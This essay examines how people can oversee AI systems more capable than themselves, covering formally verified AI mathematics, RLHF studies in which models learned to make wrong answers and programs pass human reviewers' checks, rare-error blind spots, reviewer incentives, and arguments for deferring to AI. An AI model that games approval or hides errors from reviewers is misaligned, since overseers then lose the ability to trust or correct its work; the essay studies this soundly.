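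Their claims are narrower than the title of their paper might suggest. They do not say that the prose proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Anders Hansen similarly thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

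The reply is plausible, and it largely concedes the objection. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and the other still needs human referees. OpenAI had described its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate for the main theorem but not, at least in these two cases, for the intermediate steps.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that translating mathematical prose faithfully requires resolving every ambiguity in it, which is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Like Wentworth's use of the halting problem against easy verification, their argument is about methods that must work for every possible text. People can still compare one particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

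### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, the day their paper appeared, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and come from a test of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

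That warning covers more than half of the main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) cites OpenAI's repository as saying that about 42% of them have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 have a formalisation and about 216 do not. OpenAI had earlier said that it released about 50% of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may not count the same things.

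The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating an obsolete citation. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

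Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts without saying that they worked for OpenAI. An audit of all 722 manuscripts would be some reason to trust the rest, but if outside readers found the error within hours, there are probably others that nobody has found yet.

Lean is very good at catching sign errors. A faithful formalisation of the first manuscript would have failed to compile, and OpenAI would have known about the error before publishing. But if the theorem was true, an AI system translating the manuscript into Lean might have found a different proof that compiled. The wrong sign would then have stayed in the manuscript, and the formal proof would have made the manuscript appear verified.

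Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, about 0.4%, but this is a poor guide to how many are wrong, because new mathematics has no answer key and the number of known errors depends on how much people have read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI-written proofs can be convincing and still wrong, so a quick read may miss such errors.

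Mathematicians have made slow progress reading the collection. Infobae reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries overwhelming, since the guide alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. The quality varies, though, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the citations of other people's work were better than before in the manuscripts he looked at.

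Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. This would have given readers a place to start and kept the three withdrawn manuscripts out of the first batch, assuming they had no formal proof. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would help reviewers most if it included the cases in which the model presented a flawed proof as correct. The share of such cases would give a rough idea of how far to trust an unchecked manuscript.

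### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it published the mathematics and computer science results immediately but left the release of the physics material to a committee of five outside physicists. David Gross led the committee, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

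The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have used it with great success for decades, but nobody had shown that it makes complete mathematical sense. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory exists, by constructing it rigorously and without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence. Its model finished a prose proof on 9 September, but OpenAI held it back until the Lean formalisation was complete on 16 October.

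The prose is 1,147 pages long. The committee at first kept it private and said it wanted "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises AI companies on publishing such results called for its immediate release.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint reports that the committee's members had checked whether the formalisation, about a million lines of Lean code, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but not yet the prose, writing that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They released the prose later in November. They acknowledged the controversy over the delay but defended it by saying they had a responsibility to check an important claim that they had not asked for.

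By then the prose mattered less, because within hours of the code's release other people were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that if an AI system turns a Lean proof back into prose, someone has to check that the prose faithfully describes the formal proof.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, made the sharpest criticism. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post about the October announcement, he complained that OpenAI was not saying what it meant by "existence". After the Lean code was released, he objected that it proves a weak form of existence that the official problem description rules out.

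Physicists build such a theory by starting with a grid of points in a finite box, where all the quantities are well defined, then making the grid finer and the box larger. The difficulty is to show that the answers settle down to a limit. A compactness argument shows only that the answers stay within certain bounds, which guarantees that some selection from the sequence of grids has a limit. The numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on also stay within bounds, and selecting every other number gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where you start. The argument therefore shows that there is a limit, but not that there is only one, and it gives little information about what the limit is like.

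The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Witten, specifically excludes existence in this sense as a solution unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy. Woit says that OpenAI has not established the mass gap or anything comparable, and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is therefore extremely misleading. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper that accompanies the proof acknowledges that the work proves neither a mass gap nor that the limit for an infinitely large box is unique.

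The closest thing to an answer comes from Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the exclusion. Jaffe sits on the committee, which judged that the proof clears the first of the problem's two hurdles. In Mint's report, Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he doubts that it will change how physicists work. Neither the committee's judgment nor Witten's comments explain why the exclusion should not apply.

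Woit seems right that OpenAI and the committee need to say which properties of the limit they have established and why these are enough. But the result could fall short of the prize description and still be a major achievement. Jaffe and Witten themselves wrote that even a detailed construction of the theory in a finite volume would be a major breakthrough.

The argument over what OpenAI had proved extended to the related material. The October announcement referred to "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles and every force except gravity. Woit replied that the theory in question has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. This dispute is not about logic, so Woit's objection would stand even if all million lines of code were correct.

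### From checking the argument to checking the statement

Referees had been unable to fully check a proof before. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a grocer's pile. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct. They could not certify it because they had not been able to check all of the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

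The Kepler referees understood much of the argument but would not certify it, while the Yang–Mills committee declared itself satisfied without claiming to understand the argument fully. This does not mean that the committee had lower standards, because it could leave checking the argument to Lean and concentrate on whether the formal statement fits the problem, whereas the referees had to vouch for the argument itself.

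Checking that a theorem has been formally stated correctly is a much smaller job than checking its proof, and for some theorems it makes human oversight of a superior system look quite feasible. The Kepler conjecture fits into one sentence. A mathematician who could never have proved it can read a formal version, look up the definitions of a ball and of density, and be confident that it states the conjecture correctly. Formalisation has also become much faster. Hales's project took eleven years, while GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. But Hales wrote a new version of his proof for his team to follow, so people took part in matching the prose to the code, and 17 hours left little time for that.

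Even reading the Yang–Mills statement requires a specialist, and specialists disagree about whether it amounts to a solution. Very few people know enough physics and Lean to judge for themselves. Others have to decide whether to believe the committee or Woit, so they are again in the position of a reviewer who cannot assess the work.

The committee at least had a problem description from 2000 to compare the formal statement with, and two of the people who knew it best had written it. Many of the 722 manuscripts may have no such description. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in them are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If a system chooses the question, writes the formal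 statement and proves it, a person has no independent text to check that statement against. A reviewer can still ask whether the manuscript describes the statement accurately and whether it matters, but both require an understanding of the subject.

Checking only the statement also leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. They read proofs for methods and intermediate results they can use elsewhere, and formally verifying the main theorem does not verify these. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports. A mathematician who wants to use the Navier–Stokes paper's bound on φ in another proof must either confirm the four derivatives by hand or use the Lean version, which needs five.

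## Why the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss

Most AI output comes without a formal proof, so reviewers have to judge it by reading it. As systems improve, there are fewer errors to find, but those that remain tend to be harder to spot. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, developers train them on the approval of people who cannot see every mistake, and the mistakes people can see are often the first to be fixed.

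### Good writing is no longer a sign of good work

Reviewers don't check everything with the same care. They look for signs of how much checking a piece of work needs, and with human authors one of the best signs is the writing. Terence Tao described this in mathematics in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, from early 2026. A terrible mathematician would also write terribly about mathematics and emphasise the wrong things, so an experienced reader could often dismiss a bad proof without finding the mistake. Tao said AI "has broken that signal", and he thinks it is much better at sounding right than at being right.

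Suppose half of the proofs that reach a journal editor are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones are well written but only 20% of the wrong ones are. A well-written proof then has an 80% chance of being correct. Now suppose AI systems write all the proofs, half are still correct, and 95% of both kinds are well written. A well-written proof now has only a 50% chance of being correct, so the editor can no longer use the quality of the writing to judge correctness. The editor knows as much mathematics as before, but their sensitivity to errors has fallen because it depended partly on the writing.

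The quality of the writing was never a perfect sign of whether a proof was correct. Andrew Wiles was an excellent mathematician, but the first proof of Fermat's last theorem he presented, in 1993, had a serious flaw that a reviewer found and Wiles needed another year to fix. Some AI mathematics is also still badly written, as Roland Bauerschmidt's remark about deleting some of OpenAI's manuscripts suggests. If some of those manuscripts are correct, a reader who judged them by the writing would throw away good work.

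People also predict how well an AI system will do on a task from how hard the task is for humans, even where the two are unrelated, according to *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024). A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one, but some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for machines, and vice versa (Moravec's paradox). A reviewer who judges AI this way will study the hard parts of an answer and skim the easy ones. They may then miss an error they were competent to recognise immediately, because their attention was on the harder parts.

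There is little evidence that fluency itself causes reviewers to miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes doctors more likely to accept wrong recommendations, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Tao's remarks are based on his experience as an expert rather than on measurement. A direct test would present the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose and compare how often reviewers catch them.

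### Training on human approval

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate the model's answers or pick the better of two. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This should make the model more accurate if the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they can't, an answer that only looks right scores as high as one that is right, and the training may unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing.

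Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens, using two models that were small even then. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reviewers were 35 native English speakers hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions, and the reviewers did not know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF training.

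Correctness barely changed, but approval rose and the reviewers' judgement got worse:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

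The share of wrong outputs accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is 100% minus the catch rate. In programming, the catch rate fell from about 70% to 52% after the training. In the first reading condition, reviewers made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. Their effort had not dropped. Those who read passages used the full three minutes before and after the training, and those who reviewed programs spent slightly more time on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

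In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated human approval, since reviewers in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After this training, wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote, usually three to five, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all of its reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

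Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness instead of imitated approval. Correctness then improved, and the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose much less. This suggests the problem lay in what the training rewarded.

Later work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could not reward correct answers, and the language model could only raise its score by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

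They then reran the condition with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out the text that had been missing, accuracy stayed close to chance. The rerun shows that approval training can improve a model's accuracy, but it did not include human reviewers, so it does not show whether the training changes how often reviewers catch errors.

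The programming results hold up better. The code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. In a reply included in that version, the original team says that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long texts.

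This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice, whereas the reading task shows what can happen when whoever hands out the reward cannot check the answer. This is still relevant to competence asymmetry, because a rater who has the passage but cannot understand it is not much better placed than a reward model that never saw it. In the rerun, the model became much more accurate once the information needed for a right answer was available. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, though with feedback from users rather than paid raters.

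### Improvement can remove the visible errors first

Errors can also become harder to see on average without any single error becoming more convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that System A makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer can see 150 of them, or 75%. Its successor, System B, makes 60 errors, and the same reviewer can see 15 of them, or 25%.

| System | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors the reviewer sees | Errors the reviewer misses | Catch rate |
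|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| B | 60 | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| C | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |

Errors fall by 70% from A to B, but missed errors fall only from 50 to 45. The catch rate drops from 75% to 25%, although the reviewer has not changed. Someone looking only at this rate might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

B is still the better system, with or without a reviewer, but the review is much less useful because reading 1,000 outputs now catches 15 errors instead of 150. The reviewer's objections are also less reliable. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, reviewing A's outputs gives 40 false alarms and 150 real catches, so about 79% of the objections are justified. Reviewing B's outputs gives 47 false alarms and 15 real catches, so only about 24% are justified.

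B can lose its advantage if people use it more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose screening becomes twice as accurate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

Visible errors are likely to be fixed first, because developers hear about errors from people who noticed them, raters penalise the mistakes they recognise, and tests catch the failures that somebody thought to test for. But the catch rate falls only if improvement removes a larger share of the visible errors than of the hidden ones. The improvement from A to B removed 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones. If it had removed 70% of each, the result would be System C, and the catch rate would stay at 75%.

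The share of remaining errors that reviewers catch can even rise. A medical system connected to a reliable database of drug interactions may stop making errors that most doctors would have overlooked, but still make mistakes about a patient's circumstances that any doctor who knows the patient would notice. Training against a formal proof checker penalises a faulty step whether or not a person could have seen it. Reviewers who learn more or get better tools can also find some of the errors they used to miss.

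Another way to put this is in terms of how alike the errors of people and AI systems are. Suppose a reviewer checks answers by working them out, and gets 75% right. If the system's errors had nothing to do with the reviewer's own, the reviewer would know the right answer in 75% of the cases where the system was wrong, however rare those cases became. The catch rate falls if the remaining errors gather on the questions that people also get wrong. To find out whether this is happening, one could give the same questions to people and to a series of increasingly capable models, and check whether they fail together more often than their separate accuracies predict. (The reviewers would have to work alone, since using an AI system can itself change which errors people make.)

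The limited evidence from real systems is indirect and mixed. METR found that more of the newer Claude model's passing patches failed to do their main job, which fits the pattern of A and B. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the mistakes that reviewers usually look for became rarer, but the programs did not become more correct overall. But the much more recent agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still made a leap in reasoning that an expert noticed. As long as some tasks are hard for machines but easy for people, even a very good system may keep making errors that an ordinary reviewer can see.

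### Rare errors and the price of looking for them

The example assumes that the reviewer keeps catching every error they can see, which research on visual search suggests is optimistic. In visual search, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues found people become much more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, which is now called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one of the artificial baggage-screening experiments, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to the effect.

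*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where at most 10% of the images contained one. In the example, only 1.5% of System B's outputs contain an error that the reviewer can see. If the reviewer missed 40% of these, 6 more errors would get through, for a total of 51. That is one more than with System A, assuming the reviewer caught every error they could see when errors were common.

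Two explanations of the low-prevalence effect have little to do with competence. One is that people need stronger evidence before they object when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The other is that people's attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attributed misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

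*Flow-by-Flow* applies the finding to AI, arguing that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, so highly accurate output may take more effort to check than less accurate output. This is plausible, but it is an inference from people searching images. Following an argument line by line is a different task, and the effect may be larger or smaller there.

Rarity also weakens the incentive to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which motivating people to review an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. A simple version shows why. A firm pays a reviewer a fixed sum for every output that turns out to be correct. Checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and for now we can assume that it reveals any error. A reviewer who does not check still gets paid whenever the system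 was right, so checking only earns them something when the system was wrong. If the system's error rate is p, then checking is worthwhile only if

p × payment ≥ $1, or payment ≥ $1/p.

The payment per correct output must be at least $5 when the system is wrong 20% of the time, about $17 at 6%, and $1,000 at 0.1%. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment rule solves this problem if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work. The cost of sustaining any given level of effort still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than 1/p. Their model does not allow negative payments, so it understates the incentive to check for a surgeon or an engineer who could lose their licence over one missed error.

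Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. There is some field evidence that better systems make people try less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess nearly 8,000 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one were more alert and more critical.

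Workers who use AI are sometimes right to put in less effort. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), workers who judge the AI's ability correctly put less effort into each project but complete more projects, and their total output rises as the AI improves. In the model, output can fall only if workers overestimate the AI and reduce their effort too much.

Yin and colleagues' result doesn't depend on a competence gap between reviewer and system, because they assume that a reviewer who makes a full effort catches every error. Adding a gap makes the incentive problem worse. A check finds an error in 15% of System A's outputs but in only 1.5% of System B's, so the smallest payment that makes checking worthwhile rises tenfold, from about $6.70 to $67, although the error rate falls by only 70%. Even with the higher payment, the reviewer will find at most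 the 15 visible errors, because no payment will help them see the other 45.

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose has the same limit. The firm plants errors in a small share of the outputs and pays reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of outputs contain planted errors and the bonus is $20, checking earns an average of $1 per output, however reliable the system is. But somebody already understands each planted error, as in experiments, because the firm either altered a correct output or reused a past AI error that people had corrected. The bonus gives reviewers a reason to stay alert for mistakes they can recognise, but it doesn't help them recognise others.

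It may not even work well for alertness. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It used bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

To separate the effects of rarity and competence, one could mix System B's 60 errors with 60 correct outputs and give them to a rested reviewer who knows that half are wrong. If the reviewer now catches errors they missed in daily work, and isn't simply objecting to everything, they probably missed them because errors were rare there. Any errors they still miss, despite ample time and an honest effort, are ones they lack the competence to see.

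## The argument for deferring to the more accurate system

A reviewer may suspect that an output is wrong without being able to show it, and know that the system has a better record than they do on this kind of task. There is a simple argument for accepting the output anyway:

1. The system is right more often than the reviewer.
2. The reviewer cannot tell which cases are the exceptions.
3. So when the two disagree, the system is probably right.
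4. So the reviewer should always give way.

A reviewer defers when they adopt an answer because its source is more reliable than they are, without checking the reasoning behind it. People do this all the time, for example when they accept a pharmacist's word that two drugs are safe to take together.

But a reviewer who always defers corrects none of the system's errors, and stops producing the independent evidence that could show the first premise has become false. Suppose a program that reads scans is right 95% of the time until the hospital buys new scanners, and only 75% of the time afterwards. The hospital's radiologists are right 80% of the time, so they should now trust their own readings over the program's. If they read each scan on their own first, they would see their disagreements with the program rise from about 23% of scans to about 35%. But the hospital's records will show perfect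 agreement before and after the change if the radiologists sign whatever the program reports.

This trap does not refute any step of the argument. Deferring may be the best bet in each individual case, even though deferring in every case causes the damage.

Something similar can happen to a whole population. In 1988 Alan Rogers simulated people in a changing world who must learn which behaviour currently works best. They can experiment, which takes effort and often fails, or copy somebody else with little effort. Copying works well while many others are gathering fresh information, so more people copy, until much of what they copy is out of date. The population ends up doing no better than if copying had been impossible. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system that learns from everybody at once and that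 anyone can copy without effort. The population still did no better. The AI in this simulation is only as accurate as the average person, so the result does not carry over directly to a more accurate system. But it shows how each person can have a good reason to stop gathering fresh information, even though everyone depends on somebody continuing to gather it.

### What the numbers say about a disagreement

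Take 100 yes-or-no questions, a system that is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong where the system is wrong. On average,

- both are right on 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 questions,
- only the system is right on 0.95 × 0.20, or 19,
- only the reviewer is right on 0.05 × 0.80, or 4,
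- both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20, or 1.

They disagree on 23 questions, and the system is right on 19 of these. The odds in its favour are 19 to 4, or 4.75 to 1. In general, if s is the system's accuracy and r the reviewer's,

odds that the system is right in a disagreement = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [r/(1 − r)].

For a system that is right 99% of the time, this gives 99 ÷ 4, or about 25 to 1.

So the third step of the argument holds up well. The fourth step makes a stronger claim, that the reviewer should always defer, whatever they know about the case. Overriding the system is the better choice if evidence specific to the case favours the reviewer's answer by more than 4.75 to 1. Suppose the program reports a new fracture, and the radiologist finds last year's X-ray of the same bone, showing the same dark line. The line would be far more likely to appear there if the fracture were old, so the radiologist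 should override a program that is right 95% of the time, and probably one that is right 99% of the time.

A reviewer's own confidence can also be evidence of this kind. An accuracy of 80% is an average over easy and hard questions. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the reviewer feels sure about 400 and gets 98% of those right, but gets only 68% of the other 600 right. The system is right 95% of the time in both groups. If the reviewer overrides the system only when they feel sure, the number of errors falls from 50 to 38. If the system is instead right 99% of the time in both groups, the same policy raises the number of errors from 10 to 14, because the system is now more accurate than the reviewer even on the questions the reviewer feels sure about.

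The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise. Reviewers should always defer to the system unless they can tell when their own judgment is likely to be right, in which case they should sometimes overrule it. The more accurate the system becomes, the more confident they must be to do so. Firms can also send people only the cases the system flags as uncertain, but then they rely on the system to flag the right ones.

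The argument also assumes that all errors are equally bad, and that the reviewer must choose between the two answers. Many reviewers can instead order another test or ask a specialist. If this second look costs $1 and reliably prevents an error that would cost $10, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. In the example, the system is wrong in 4 of the 23 cases where it and the reviewer disagree, or 17%, but in only 1 of the 77 where they agree. The reviewer should therefore ask for a second look at every disagreement, even though the system is probably right. This would find 4 of the system's 5 errors and require 19 unnecessary checks. If the system were right 99% of the time, the chance of an error in a disagreement would fall to about 4%, and a $1 second look would no longer be worthwhile.

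### Shared errors

People and AI systems often make the same mistakes. Both may be looking at the same blurred image, or the system may have learned from people who shared the reviewer's misconceptions. The table keeps the system's accuracy at 95% and the reviewer's at 80%, and varies how many of the system's five errors the reviewer also makes.

| System errors the reviewer shares (of 5) | Disagreements in 100 cases | Odds that the system is right in a disagreement | Wrong answers both accept |
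|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4 to 1 | 0 of 75 |
| 1 (independent errors) | 23 | 4.75 to 1 | 1 of 77 |
| 3 | 19 | 8.5 to 1 | 3 of 81 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 to 1 | 4 of 83 |
| 5 | 15 | certain | 5 of 85 |

Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to the system. If the reviewer shares four of the system's five errors, the odds that the system is right in a disagreement rise from 4.75 to 1 to 16 to 1, although neither party's accuracy has changed. But shared errors also make the reviewer less useful. Rechecking every disagreement would catch only one of the five errors, and the reviewer's agreement would add little evidence that the system is right. An answer that both accept is right 98.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 95.2% of the time if they share four errors, which is barely more than for the system's answer alone.

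A reviewer therefore needs to know how far their errors overlap with the system's, and even professionals seem to get this wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which radiologists received an AI system's predictions, extra information about the patient's context, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own information, a mistake that leads people to count the same evidence twice and read too much into agreement. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

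### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers debated a similar argument about human experts before anyone applied it to AI. They call someone an epistemic authority for you if that person is much better placed than you to know the truth about some subject. The best-known defence of deferring to such people is Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She modelled her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On her account, if an authority believes something, this gives you a reason to believe it that replaces your other reasons and "is not simply added to them". Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski allows that an object or even a strategy can be an authority, so her account could include a computer program.

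The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces to Raz and Zagzebski. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often if you adopt its view outright. Any compromise between its judgement and yours risks making you less accurate. In the earlier example, a reviewer who always defers to the system is right 95% of the time. One who insists on their own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, is right about 91% of the time (76 + ¾ × 19 + ¼ × 4).

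Nick Bostrom extended the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more intelligent than people. His principle of epistemic deference holds that a future superintelligence's beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He applied this even to the question of which values such a system should have, which we could leave partly to the system rather than rely on our own flawed understanding.

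The principle is about what a superintelligence believes, but a reviewer sees only its output. Bostrom himself warns that a superintelligence need not share human values. If it had other goals, it might know the right answer and give a different one. The deference argument therefore requires the system's outputs, not just its beliefs, to be right more often than the reviewer's judgements, including in cases where a wrong output would serve the system's goals.

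Critics of preemption object to throwing away one's own reasons. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption gives especially bad results when you and the authority already agree. The arithmetic above supports him as long as errors are at least partly independent. When the reviewer and the system separately reach the same answer, it is right 98.7% of the time, but a reviewer who replaces their own reasons with the system's verdict can justifiably be only 95% confident. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) argues that, as a general policy, we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

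The critics are right about an ideal reviewer, because someone who weighs all the evidence correctly can't become less accurate on average by considering more of it. But the track-record argument is about people who weigh evidence badly, and a reviewer who is much worse than the system at a task may well be one of them. The random compromise in the example did worse than deference because the reviewer had no good way to choose which disagreements to insist on. So the dispute depends on the second premise, and how well people can recognise the exceptions is partly an empirical question.

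### How a novice can recognise an authority

The argument's first premise is that the system is the better judge, and a reviewer who wants to defer must first establish this. The system must also be better by a large enough margin. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, notes that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. By the formula, when the two disagree, the odds favor the first by only about 1.13 to 1, so almost any evidence specific to the case would justify not deferring.

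Alvin Goldman examines how a layperson can choose between rival experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He discusses five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals and credentials they have received, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't assess experts' arguments directly. They can notice which expert answers objections more quickly and smoothly, but this is a poor way to judge an AI system that writes fluently whether or not it is right. Agreement among experts also counts for much less if they did not reach their views independently. A reviewer who asks five language models may get the same mistake five times if the models learned from much the same text.

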